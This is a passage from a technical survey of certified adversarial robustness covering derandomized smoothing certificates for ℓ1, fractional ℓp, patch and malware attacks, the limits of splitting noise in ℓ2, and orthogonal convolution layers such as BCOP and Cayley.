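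At the strongest noise in the CIFAR-10 experiments, λ is about 6.06 and there are 3,091 votes. A radius of 4 corresponds to 1,020 one-level steps. Each step can move one vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. A certificate at this radius therefore requires a lead of about 2,040 votes, or 66% of the total. If two classes tie, DSSN predicts whichever comes first in a fixed order. Because this makes the outcome of a tie predictable, Levine and Feizi's certificates include changes exactly as large as the stated radius.

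The guarantee covers only altered images whose values also lie on the q + 1 levels. Levine and Feizi consider this a loose restriction, because an altered image must have such values to be saved in a standard file. But if a system accepts unrounded values, a change of just over half a level can cross a split point, so the same counting argument guarantees only half the radius.

### Why the offsets must differ

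Giving every input value the same offset makes the classifier useless for large λ, although it is the simplest choice and the proof allows it. All split points then coincide, and whenever the shared split point is 1 or more, every value becomes 0.5 and the base classifier receives a uniform grey square. This happens in a fraction (2λ − 1)/(2λ) of the votes. At λ = 6.06 the fraction is 92%, so about 2,836 of the 3,091 votes would be based on the same grey square for every photograph.

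When λ exceeds 1, the grey votes form a majority, so the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input. Levine and Feizi use this case to show that the certificate can be too cautious. The formula uses only the vote shares and the Lipschitz constant, so it gives a finite radius even though the prediction can never change.

With different offsets, each noisy image keeps some information. At λ = 6.06, about 8% of the values have a split point below 1 in any given vote, or roughly 250 of the 3,072 colour values on CIFAR-10. The noisy image shows only whether each of these was above or below its split, and the rest are exactly 0.5. Over the full set of votes, every value is informative at least once.

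Levine and Feizi generate the offsets with a standard pseudorandom number generator and store its seed with the classifier, because the certificate requires the same offsets every time. The choice of seed made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the best certified accuracy at each radius varied by at most 0.65 percentage points across three seeds.

### Why additive noise cannot use the same shortcut

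When λ is exactly 0.5, splitting noise and uniform additive noise are almost the same for a single input value. The split replacement x̃ᵢ has the same distribution as (xᵢ + εᵢ)/2 + 1/4, a rescaling of the additive version. Even so, additive noise cannot be derandomized as splitting noise can, by letting one number determine the noise in every input value. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two pixels.

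Let the base classifier return 1 if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. If the same random number, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, is added to both pixels, it cancels when the classifier compares them. For the input (0.8, 0.2) the difference is always 0.6, so the smoothed score is 1. For (0.6, 0.4) the difference is always 0.2, so the score is 0. The two inputs are only 0.4 apart in ℓ1, so a 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz score, with λ = 0.5, could change by at most 0.4.

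On the same example, splitting noise with one shared split point s makes the first noisy pixel exceed the second by 0.5 if s falls between the two original values, and makes the noisy pixels equal otherwise. The score is therefore the gap between the two original pixels, which is 0.6 for the first input and 0.2 for the second. This change of 0.4 is exactly the maximum that the theorem allows. Shared additive noise preserves the exact difference between two pixels, but with a shared split the difference can be recovered only by combining many votes.

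Levine and Feizi also prove that, at λ = 0.5, the two kinds of noise produce matching distributions of whole noisy images only when all the noise values are independent. Exact counting would take exponentially many votes only in that case.

### Certified accuracy

Levine and Feizi compared DSSN with uniform additive noise under conditions as close as possible to those of Yang and colleagues. They trained a 40-layer WideResNet-40 on CIFAR-10 at 15 noise levels and ran certification on all 10,000 test images. For additive noise, they retrained the networks with the published code and came within 1.5 percentage points of the original results. They give noise levels as the standard deviation of the uniform noise, σ = λ/√3, up to σ = 3.5.

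Some networks were also trained to give similar outputs for clean and noisy versions of an image, a method called stability training. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 70.54 | 58.43 | 43.16 | 25.98 | 17.12 |
| Uniform noise, stability training | 71.09 | 60.36 | 47.08 | 38.55 | 27.12 |
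| DSSN | 72.25 | 63.07 | 51.33 | 42.66 | 33.64 |
| DSSN, stability training | 71.23 | 61.04 | 49.39 | 42.67 | 36.46 |

DSSN's advantage grows with the radius. At radius 0.5 it is just over one percentage point, but at radius 4 the best DSSN network certifies 36.46% of images, compared with 27.12% for the best network with uniform noise. Without stability training, DSSN certifies almost twice as many images at radius 4 as uniform noise does, and its clean accuracy is higher (65.40% versus 53.38%).

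The best additive result at radius 4 comes from a network with σ = 2.5, where λ is 4.33. A unanimous vote certifies a radius of λ, so an image needs about 96% of the vote to reach radius 4. With the DSSN network at σ = 3.5, it needs only the 66% lead worked out above. Stronger noise lowers the requirement, but the base classifier must then classify noisier images, which splitting noise makes easier.

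Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap by also training uniform-noise networks with extra data, through either ImageNet pre-training or additional unlabelled photographs. These networks certified 74% at radius 0.5, more than DSSN, and 63% at radius 1, about the same as DSSN. At radius 4 the best of them reached 33%, below the 36.46% that DSSN achieved without extra data. Levine and Feizi did not test DSSN with extra data, so the comparison probably understates DSSN's advantage.

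On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used ResNet-50 networks at σ = 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5 and measured certified accuracy on a sample of 500 images. DSSN outperformed additive noise in every setting, with or without stability training. This matters because many deterministic methods from the same period could not handle ImageNet.

### Where the improvement comes from

DSSN differs from uniform additive smoothing in that it counts votes exactly and gives the base classifier a different kind of noisy image. To separate these effects, Levine and Feizi also tested SSN with independent split points and 100,000 random samples. This version combines the new kind of image with the old statistical procedure.

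At the lowest noise level, σ = 0.15, all three methods performed about equally, and additive noise with stability training slightly outperformed DSSN. At intermediate levels, DSSN outperformed additive noise and random SSN, which were very similar, so most of the gain came from exact counting. At high levels, the largest gap was between additive noise and random SSN, so the main gain came from the different images. Exact counting added less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, particularly at high noise.

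Levine and Feizi describe the first gain as eliminating estimation error, but the sampling error itself is small. With 100,000 copies, a top share of 80% and λ = 6.06, the confidence bound reduces the certified radius by only about 0.05. A larger loss can come from the one-sided formula, which exact counting makes unnecessary. If the top class gets 60% of the votes and the runner-up 15%, the one-sided formula gives a certified radius of 0.2λ, while the exact shares give 0.45λ. Using exact shares also lets DSSN certify inputs on which no class gets a majority.

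The second gain is that splitting noise makes uninformative values easier to ignore. With uniform additive noise and λ above 0.5, a noisy value between 1 − λ and λ is equally likely whatever the original value was, so it carries no information about the original. At σ = 3.5 this interval runs from about −5.1 to 6.1 and contains 92% of noisy values. The base classifier has to learn to ignore this whole range while still using the rare values outside it. Under splitting noise, the same 92% of values are all exactly 0.5, so the classifier only has to learn to ignore one number.

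A simple function converts each additive noisy value into the corresponding split value by mapping the useless interval to 0.5 and rescaling the rest. Levine and Feizi therefore tested whether a network could learn this conversion. They placed a denoising network in front of the classifier and trained it in three ways: to preserve the classifier's output, to restore the original pixel values, and to restore the pixel values and then retrain the whole system on noisy images. At σ of 2 and above, random SSN still outperformed additive noise with any of the three denoisers. One possible explanation is that the denoiser also has difficulty learning the wide useless interval.

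Stability training helped uniform noise at every radius in the table. For DSSN, it lowered the best certified accuracy at radii up to 2.5, made no difference at 3 and helped at 3.5 and 4. At radius 4, certified accuracy rose from 33.64% to 36.46%, but the network's clean accuracy fell from 65.40% to 54.96%. On ImageNet, stability training appeared to reduce DSSN's clean accuracy at high noise levels. Levine and Feizi do not settle on a cause.

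### Running time

On one NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card, DSSN certified a CIFAR-10 image in 0.41 seconds at σ = 3.5, while the additive method took 13.44 seconds, 32.8 times as long. At this noise level, Levine and Feizi ran the network 3,091 times for DSSN and 100,064 times for the additive method, including the 64 runs that choose its candidate class. The additive method therefore needed 32.4 times as many runs, which explains nearly all of the difference in time. Certifying the full test set would take about 68 minutes with DSSN and 37 hours with additive noise.

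The number of runs DSSN needs is proportional to the noise level. At σ = 0.5 it needs 441, while the additive method still uses 100,000. The number is also proportional to q, so a finer set of input levels would require more runs. Images with 16 bits per colour value instead of 8 would need 257 times as many for the same λ, which is about 794,000 at σ = 3.5.

DSSN compares less favourably with the random methods when predictions don't need a certificate. Levine and Feizi measured the random methods' clean accuracy with only 64 noisy copies per image. DSSN's predictions are exact, but the classifier has to keep counting votes until no other class can catch up, which takes about half of the 3,091 runs at σ = 3.5 even if every vote agrees.

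### Later ℓ1 results

Standard smoothing certificates cover every input within the radius, including those with pixel values below 0 or above 1. No real image has such values, and a system can reject them immediately, so a pixel at 0.9, for instance, can rise by only 0.1. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, derive new formulas that take these limits into account and report significant improvements in certified ℓ1 robustness without changing the classifier or the noise. The 2021 certificates may therefore no longer be the best available in ℓ1.

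*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher certified accuracies. With uniform noise, it reports 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ1 radius 3, where DSSN reaches 42.67%. The paper does not include DSSN in its comparison.

These numbers come from an approximation of the network's votes on noisy images, not from counting them. The method runs the network once on the clean image and approximates its behaviour nearby with a linear function. From this it derives an approximate distribution of class probabilities, draws 100,000 samples from that distribution and computes a confidence bound. The bound accounts for sampling error, but not for the difference between the approximation and the network's actual votes. Lin and colleagues bound the error of one step in the approximation, assuming that the class scores vary little. Their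 derivation assumes Gaussian noise, and they leave other noise distributions to future work.

Their own baselines suggest that the approximation error is large. They trained their CIFAR-10 network without noise. For a network trained this way, ordinary smoothing, which counts votes, certified only 8.4% of test images at radius zero under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, while the new method certified 85.4%. If the correct class had a majority of the votes on 85% of the images, counting would have found it. The ℓ1 results show the same discrepancy. Under uniform noise at radius 3, counting votes certified 9.1%, against the 81.0% reported for the new method. The higher figures therefore cannot be certified accuracies of the smoothed classifier, and they do not supersede those of DSSN.

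## Exact smoothing for other kinds of perturbation

Splitting noise gives exact ℓ1 certificates because a small change to the input can alter only a limited share of the votes, and there are few enough votes to count them all. Both conditions also hold for attacks that change a few input values by any amount, or that overwrite one patch of an image or one stretch of a file. The conditions are much harder to meet in ℓ2, where exact smoothing has so far worked only for very simple classifiers.

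### Distances with p below 1

The ℓp formula also measures distance when p is between 0 and 1, although the result is not a norm because it violates the triangle inequality. The sum Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ, without the final root, still obeys it. With p = 1/2, changing one value from 0 to 1 adds 1 to this sum, and changing it by 0.01 adds 0.1. Small changes add more for their size than in ℓ1, so the distance mainly limits how many values an attacker can change. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models*, extend splitting noise to these distances. They note that no such attacks have emerged in practice and describe the defence as proactive.

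In the ℓ1 method, the cuts for each input value are 2λ apart, so they separate two values at distance z with probability z/(2λ), up to a maximum of 1. The new method also draws the spacing Λ at random for each input value. Averaging over narrow and wide spacings gives a probability that rises steeply at first and then flattens. To make it equal zᵖ/α, for a chosen α of at least 1, Levine and Feizi draw the spacing as follows:

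- With probability 1 − 1/α there is no cut, which hides the value completely.
- With probability p/α the spacing is 1.
- With probability (1 − p)/α the spacing lies between 0 and 1, with density pΛᵖ⁻¹.

The union bound then works as in the ℓ1 case. Each class's vote share is 1/α-Lipschitz with respect to Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ, so the prediction cannot change while this sum stays below α(pA − pB)/2. Raising that limit to the power 1/p gives the ℓp radius. Because the pieces now vary in width, a midpoint no longer identifies a piece, so the base classifier receives both endpoints of the piece instead.

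Counting the votes exactly is harder than in ℓ1 because the possible outcomes for a value are no longer equally likely. Levine and Feizi use an optimization program to find a distribution in which every probability is a whole multiple of 1/B, so a list of B noisy images represents it exactly. The resulting split probability is never above the target and at most 0.02 below it. Only an excess would invalidate the guarantee, so the certificates remain exact. The method uses 1,000α votes, or 18,000 at the strongest noise in the main experiments.

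The table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The comparison converts ℓ1 certificates from splitting noise into the fractional distance. The third column shows how many colour values an attacker could switch from black to full brightness within the radius.

| p | Radius | Values fully changed | Converted ℓ1 certificate | Fractional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 3 | 42.69 | 56.74 |
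| 1/2 | 40 | 6 | 28.70 | 42.26 |
| 1/2 | 80 | 8 | 6.98 | 16.28 |
| 1/3 | 90 | 4 | 35.54 | 55.66 |
| 1/3 | 360 | 7 | 24.75 | 44.11 |
| 1/3 | 720 | 8 | 6.07 | 20.84 |

The radii look large only because the sum is raised to the power 1/p. At α = 18, even a unanimous vote certifies a sum of 9, which gives a radius of 81 for p = 1/2 and 729 for p = 1/3. The fractional method does better because the base classifier can distinguish smaller differences. With α = 18 and p = 1/2, the cuts separate two values 0.01 apart ten times as often as ℓ1 splitting noise with the same limit. On ImageNet, one network certified many images at an ℓ1/2 radius close to 80, with clean accuracy above 50%.

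As p approaches 0, every changed value counts as 1, however small the change. The method then makes α copies of the image, with each pixel visible in exactly one copy, so changing a pixel affects at most one vote. On ImageNet this took at most 100 network runs and 0.13 seconds per image on one graphics card, while an earlier randomized method by the same researchers took 16 seconds on four cards. The exact version certified somewhat fewer images, particularly on ImageNet. Its union bound is looser because it assumes that every changed pixel changes a different vote.

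### Image patches and malware

A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but they are all next to each other. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, use this fact to certify images against an attacker who may change everything inside one square of m by m pixels. Their base classifier receives a vertical band of the image, s pixels wide, with a special value replacing all other pixels. A band can start at any column and wraps around at the edge, so the classifier classifies w bands for an image w pixels wide.

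Suppose the patch covers columns i to i + m − 1. A band that starts at column x covers columns x to x + s − 1, so it touches the patch only if x lies between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1. That is m + s − 1 starting positions, wherever the patch is. The attacker can therefore lower the leading class's count by at most m + s − 1 and raise a rival's count by the same amount. The prediction is safe if the leading class is ahead of every rival by at least

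2(m + s − 1) votes,

plus one vote if a tie would go to the rival.

On CIFAR-10, with a patch 5 pixels wide and bands 4 pixels wide, the patch touches 8 of the 32 bands. If "frog" has 22 votes and "bird" has 5, the worst attack leaves frog ahead 14 to 13, so the certificate holds. If frog has only 21 votes, the attack can force a tie at 13, and the outcome depends on which class comes first in the fixed order. The votes need not add up to 32, because the base classifier votes on each band for every class whose score exceeds a threshold, which may be several classes or none.

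With these settings, Levine and Feizi certified 57.58% of CIFAR-10 test images against any 5-by-5 patch, with clean accuracy of 83.82%. An earlier method by Chiang and colleagues, which propagates lower and upper bounds through the network, certified 30.3% with clean accuracy of 47.8%. On MNIST, the earlier method certified more images, 60.4% against 52.44%. On ImageNet, band voting certified 13.9% of images against a 42-by-42 patch.

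Exact counting accounted for part of the gain. Sampling bands at random certified 50.38% of CIFAR-10 validation images, while counting all 32 bands certified 57.36%, even without the threshold. Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks, of which a patch touches (m + s − 1)². Blocks gave slightly lower certified accuracy than bands on CIFAR-10 and much lower on MNIST.

The patch size matters only when the votes are compared, so one trained network can certify patches of any size. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) contrasts this with PatchGuard, a rival defence that certifies more images at the patch size it was built for but none against a slightly larger patch. The main drawback of band voting on large images is the amount of computation it takes to run. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*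 (2023), using vision transformers as base classifiers reduces that computation and improves certified accuracy.

The same idea applies to malware detection, where an attacker alters part of a program file to make it look harmless. DRSM, by Saha and colleagues (2024), uses derandomized smoothing to classify malware. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a version that cuts a file into non-overlapping chunks, classifies each chunk separately and counts the votes. This version certifies files against attacks that overwrite or insert content.

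For example, a file of one million bytes cut into chunks of 10,000 bytes gives 100 votes. Overwriting 25,000 consecutive bytes changes at most four chunks, so a vote of 55 to 45 for "malicious" becomes 51 to 49 at worst, and the classification stays the same.

### Why splitting stops at ℓ1

For p of at most 1, the method bounds the probability that the noise separates each pair of values, then adds the bounds. The same approach does not work for ℓ2, because the noise it needs would hide the image completely. That noise would have to separate two values at distance z with probability at most Cz², for some constant C, so that adding over all coordinates would give a bound of C‖δ‖₂².

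Let D(a, b) be the probability that the values a and b receive different noisy versions under the same random draw. Whenever a and c receive different versions, b must differ from at least one of them. Therefore

D(a, c) ≤ D(a, b) + D(b, c).

If D(a, b) is at most C(a − b)², each of n equal steps from 0 to 1 contributes at most C/n², so the total is at most C/n. Since n can be arbitrarily large, D(0, 1) must be zero. The same holds for every other pair of values, so the base classifier cannot distinguish any two images. The argument applies to any random replacement of individual values, not only splitting.

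Stored images have only 256 levels, so n cannot exceed 255 and the probability does not have to be zero. But the same steps show that D(a, b) is at most C|a − b|/255. This is an ordinary ℓ1 bound, so the quadratic penalty adds nothing to an ℓ1 certificate.

An ℓ1 certificate gives a larger ℓ2 radius if values can only change by whole levels. Each changed value then moves by at least 1/255, so ‖δ‖₁ is at most 255‖δ‖₂². An ℓ1 radius of 4 therefore covers all whole-level changes up to an ℓ2 distance of √(4/255), or about 0.125. This is larger than the 0.072 that holds for arbitrary changes, but still below the usual benchmark of 0.141.

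Using the unsquared distance doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose every coordinate has the same kind of noise, and the sum of the probabilities over all coordinates never exceeds C‖δ‖₂. If all d values change by the same amount t, each coordinate contributes the same probability D, so d · D ≤ C√d · t and D is at most Ct/√d. This is again an ℓ1 bound, and it gives the same ℓ2 radius as the usual conversion by √d.

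These arguments rule out proofs that treat each coordinate separately and add the results. They do not rule out noise that acts on many coordinates jointly, if the proof directly bounds the probability that the noisy versions of two images differ at all. Nor do they rule out proofs that compare whole distributions of noisy images, as Gaussian smoothing does. Adding the same Gaussian noise to two different images always gives two different noisy images, but the two distributions can overlap almost completely. In 2022, Levine and Feizi left deterministic certification at ImageNet scale for p above 1 as an open problem, and singled out ℓ2.

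### Deterministic smoothing in ℓ2

One way to smooth without sampling is to evaluate the classifier on a regular grid. Kao, Ko and Lu (2020), in *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation*, do this with Bernstein polynomials, which approximate a function from its values at evenly spaced points. In one dimension the polynomial is

Bₙ(f; x) = Σₖ f(k/n) · (n choose k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k = 0, …, n.

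The polynomial is the average of f(k/n) when k is the number of successes in n trials that each succeed with probability x. It is therefore f smoothed with binomial noise, and a computer can evaluate it exactly.

The number of evaluations grows exponentially because the grid has (n + 1)ᵈ points in d dimensions. Even with n = 1, smoothing a whole CIFAR-10 image would need 2³⁰⁷² evaluations. Kao and colleagues therefore use the earlier layers to compress the image to a few features, five in the main experiments, so the grid for n = 1 has 32 points. They divide each of these layers by its spectral norm, so that a perturbation should change the features no more than it changes the image in ℓ2.

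A numerical solver looks for a point in feature space where the top two classes tie, and the method reports the distance to that point as the radius. The procedure is deterministic, but it doesn't prove that this is the nearest tie. The distance to any tie is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, whereas a certificate needs a lower bound. The equations also require the other classes to have probability exactly zero, but the softmax function that computes the probabilities cannot output zero. Kao and colleagues acknowledge further errors from their network's skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and can raise the Lipschitz constant above 1.

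Kao and colleagues report clean accuracy of 87.4% on 500 CIFAR-10 images and 6.48 seconds per image, compared with 15 seconds for randomized smoothing. Their attacks did not contradict the reported radii. But smoothing seems to have contributed little, because under one ℓ∞ attack the network kept 63.2% accuracy with it and 63.6% without it. They did not try ImageNet because of the computation required.

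Another approach is to train a single network to reproduce the Gaussian average. *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* (2020) does this by penalizing steep gradients during training, and *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) converts an existing network in one pass through the training data, without labels. Both methods run the network only once per prediction. But the Gaussian certificate applies to the exact average, which the trained network only approximates, so the radius is an estimate unless the approximation error has a proved bound.

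Fixing the random seeds in advance also makes a method deterministic, but it doesn't make the result certain. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes taking the median radius over several fixed seeds, but the theory shows only that the result is statistically close to that of the randomized procedure.

Exact Gaussian smoothing is possible if the base classifier is simple enough. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) achieves it for ensembles of decision stumps. Each stump compares one input feature with a threshold and returns one of two scores, and the ensemble averages the scores to choose between two classes. If the noise is independent across features, stumps that use different features give independent scores, so the algorithm can compute the distribution of scores for each feature and then combine these distributions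 one at a time. Rounding the scores to a grid when building the model keeps the number of possible totals manageable.

For instance, suppose three stumps each vote "high" if their own feature exceeds 0.5, and all three features equal 0.4. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, each stump votes "high" with probability 0.345. At most one does so with probability 0.726, so the smoothed classifier predicts "low" with an exact ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.726), or 0.15.

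Horváth and colleagues certified about 2,000 images of handwritten 2s and 6s in 1.2 seconds, using more than 500 stumps. Certified accuracy was up to four times that of earlier methods for tree-based models. The calculation requires the score to be a sum of functions that each use a single feature. A neural network mixes features in every layer, so its score can't be split this way. In their 2026 review, Brau and colleagues still describe the Gaussian-smoothed version of a general classifier as having no closed form.

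## Orthogonal convolutions for ℓ2: BCOP, Cayley and SOC

Exact smoothing in ℓ2 works only for very simple classifiers, so deep networks with deterministic ℓ2 certificates are usually built from 1-Lipschitz layers. Such layers are hard to construct without making the margins small.

### Why capping the largest singular value is not enough

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Spectral normalization makes a linear layer 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 by dividing its weight matrix by the largest singular value, but this also shrinks the other singular values.

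*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which spectral normalization keeps a slope below the allowed maximum. Training adjusts a diagonal matrix with entries a and b to maximize 2a + b, and neither entry may exceed 1. The best choice is a = b = 1. A gradient step of size α raises a by 2α and b by α, and normalization then divides both by the larger entry. Once a has reached 1, each step changes b to (b + α)/(1 + 2α), which settles at 0.5, half the slope that the constraint allows. Li and colleagues also found that many singular values had fallen to nearly zero in a CIFAR-10 network trained with spectral normalization.

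As gradients pass backwards through the network during training, a 1-Lipschitz layer can preserve or shorten them but never lengthen them, so any shrinkage compounds with depth. If each of 20 layers shortens the gradient by 10%, only 12% of its length remains. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, identified this as the main obstacle to building expressive 1-Lipschitz networks. The first layers receive a weak training signal, and the trained network is flatter than it needs to be. If its output changes by at most 0.12 per unit of input but the certificate is computed with a bound of 1, the certified radius is about an eighth of what the tighter bound would justify.

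An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I, so all its singular values equal 1. It preserves the length of every input in the forward pass and of every gradient in the backward pass. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot preserve the length of every input, but it still preserves the length of gradients if its rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Anil and colleagues also prove that if a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix with one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function.

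### Activations that preserve the gradient

ReLU has slope zero for negative inputs, so it removes part of the gradient even if all the weights are orthogonal. Anil and colleagues consider networks with one output, weight matrices with singular values of at most 1, and an activation that acts on each feature separately, never decreases and has slope at most 1. They prove that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

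The proof works backwards from the last layer. No layer can lengthen the gradient, so its final length can be 1 only if no layer shortens it. The last layer's weights form a single row of length 1, and the activation before it multiplies each weight by a slope between 0 and 1. The length stays at 1 only if the slope is 1 wherever the weight is not zero. For those weights, the activation at most adds a constant, so the last two linear layers merge into one. Repeating the argument merges all the layers into one linear layer. Such a network cannot represent even the absolute value |x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

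GroupSort avoids this by acting on several features at once. It divides the features into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, and it replaces a pair (a, b) by (max(a, b), min(a, b)). MaxMin can produce the absolute value in three steps:

1. A first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2).
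2. MaxMin sorts the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. A last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Both linear layers have a singular value of exactly 1.

Anil and colleagues tested how well networks with different activations can approximate a cone with slope 1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. In 512 dimensions, three-layer networks scored 0.46 with ReLU and 0.72 with MaxMin, and seven-layer networks scored 0.49 and 0.88. Sorting all the features in a layer scored 1.00 at both depths, but it is often harder to train than MaxMin. On handwritten digits, with the Lipschitz constant limited to 10, the ReLU network reached only about 8, while the GroupSort network came much closer to the limit.

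Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but only when the constraint limits the sum of absolute values in each row of the weight matrices. They left open whether the same holds when the constraint is on singular values instead.

ReLU can also work if the network has skip connections. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

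x ↦ x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. These layers are 1-Lipschitz, and networks built from them can come arbitrarily close to any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. This does not contradict the theorem about ReLU, which covers only networks without skip connections. Let W be the single row (−1, 1)/√2, with b = 0 and τ = 2. The layer then changes (x₁, x₂) to

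(x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)) = (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)),

which is exactly MaxMin.

The first theorem of Murari and colleagues puts no direct limit on the first weight matrix, which makes such networks hard to train with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant. Their second theorem limits the norm of every layer and fixes the width, so only the depth has to grow. Classifiers produce several scores, so they need a version of the theorem for functions with multiple outputs. Murari and colleagues state one, but in 2026 Brau and colleagues still describe that case as unknown.

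### Why a convolution needs its own construction

Image networks consist mostly of convolutions. A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Each pixel has several numbers, called channels. With 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image, the layer is a linear map on 65,536 numbers, and the matrix of this full map must be orthogonal.

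Flattening the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and orthogonalizing that matrix does not generally make the convolution orthogonal, because the matrix does not account for the overlap between the patches that the kernel covers. For a 3-by-3 kernel with 64 channels, the matrix is only 64 by 576, but each pixel contributes to nine patches.

A convolution can fail to be orthogonal even when its kernel, written as a matrix, has orthonormal rows. For a one-dimensional signal with one channel, the kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) is a single row with ℓ2 norm 1. Applied to the signal 1, 1, 1, 1, wrapping around at the end, it gives 1.41 at every position, which increases the signal's ℓ2 norm by 41%. Applied to 1, −1, 1, −1, it gives zero everywhere. The singular values of this convolution therefore range from 0 to 1.41.

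Dividing the kernel by √2 restores the Lipschitz bound, but the alternating signal still disappears. For k × k kernels, Li and colleagues divide by k, a method they call reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO). The resulting layer is 1-Lipschitz but does not preserve gradients.

### BCOP: composing small kernels

Some short kernels do preserve length. Suppose each pixel has two channels, and a layer leaves the first channel in place but shifts the second by one pixel, wrapping around at the edge. This is a convolution with a kernel two pixels wide, and it preserves length because it moves numbers without changing them.

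The general form uses a symmetric projector, a matrix P with P = Pᵀ = P². P keeps the part of a pixel's channel vector that lies in some subspace, and I − P keeps the part perpendicular to that subspace. The kernel [P, I − P] adds the first part of one pixel to the second part of its neighbour. Because the two parts are perpendicular, the squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths, so the total squared length over all pixels doesn't change.

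Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP), the method of Li and colleagues, composes such kernels into larger ones:

1. It orthogonalizes a matrix H that mixes the channels within each pixel.
2. It takes freely trainable matrices with half as many columns as there are channels, and makes the columns of each perpendicular and of length 1. If R is the result, P = RRᵀ is a projector.
3. It composes H with alternating vertical and horizontal kernels of the form [P, I − P]. Each vertical and horizontal pair makes the kernel one pixel larger in both directions.

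A 3-by-3 kernel needs two pairs, so the method orthogonalizes five matrices.

The composition is exact, but the orthogonalization uses an iterative algorithm by Björck and Bowie that has to stop after finitely many steps. In its simplest form, each step replaces a matrix A by

A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)),

which changes every singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975, 0.9991 and 0.999999. Li and colleagues use 20 steps. Anil and colleagues found that two or three steps per pass were enough during most of training, if they used 15 or more at the end.

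Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, object that BCOP comes with no bound on this approximation error. In exact arithmetic, however, stopping early loses a little of the gradient but keeps the Lipschitz bound, and therefore the certificate, valid. A singular value that starts between 0 and 1 rises towards 1 without passing it, and one that starts slightly above 1 drops below it after one step, so H is then at most 1-Lipschitz. The eigenvalues of the approximate projector lie between 0 and 1, and for an eigenvalue p the kernel averages two neighbouring values with weights p and 1 − p, which cannot increase the length.

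Another difficulty is that the set of orthogonal convolutions is split into separate pieces. A projector's rank, the dimension of the subspace it keeps, is a whole number, so gradual training cannot change it. Li and colleagues prove that for 2-by-2 kernels with n channels there are at least 2(n + 1)² pieces, or 8,450 for 64 channels. BCOP fixes the rank of every projector at half the number of channels. Li and colleagues show that with 2n channels, this one piece can reproduce every convolution that the construction allows on n channels, but this requires four times as many parameters. The construction still cannot represent some two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions.

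The rest of the network has to change too. Networks usually pad an image with zeros before a convolution, but Li and colleagues show that a convolution with zero padding can be orthogonal only if its kernel covers a single pixel. They therefore let the kernel wrap around to the opposite edge. To shrink the image without losing any information, they move each 2 by 2 block of pixels into four channels instead of skipping pixels. They also leave out skip connections and batch normalization, which rescales features during training.

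After training, the kernel can be computed once and stored, so a forward pass takes the same compute as an ordinary convolution. The kernel has to be rebuilt at every training step, however. With a batch of 128 images, a step took 0.138 seconds, compared with 0.041 seconds for an unconstrained network.

### Cayley: orthogonalizing each frequency

The Cayley transform produces an orthogonal matrix directly, without iteration. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, which means that Aᵀ = −A, and computes

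Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Since Aᵀ = −A, transposing Q gives Qᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). The factors commute, so they cancel in QᵀQ and leave I. I + A is always invertible because the eigenvalues of A are imaginary, so those of I + A cannot be zero. Any square matrix B gives a suitable A = B − Bᵀ, so training can adjust B freely.

In two dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix has only one free number a:

A = [[0, a], [−a, 0]].

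The inverse of I + A is [[1, −a], [a, 1]] / (1 + a²), and I − A is [[1, −a], [a, 1]]. Multiplying them gives

Q = [[1 − a², −2a], [2a, 1 − a²]] / (1 + a²).

This is an anticlockwise rotation through the angle 2 arctan(a). For a = ½ it is

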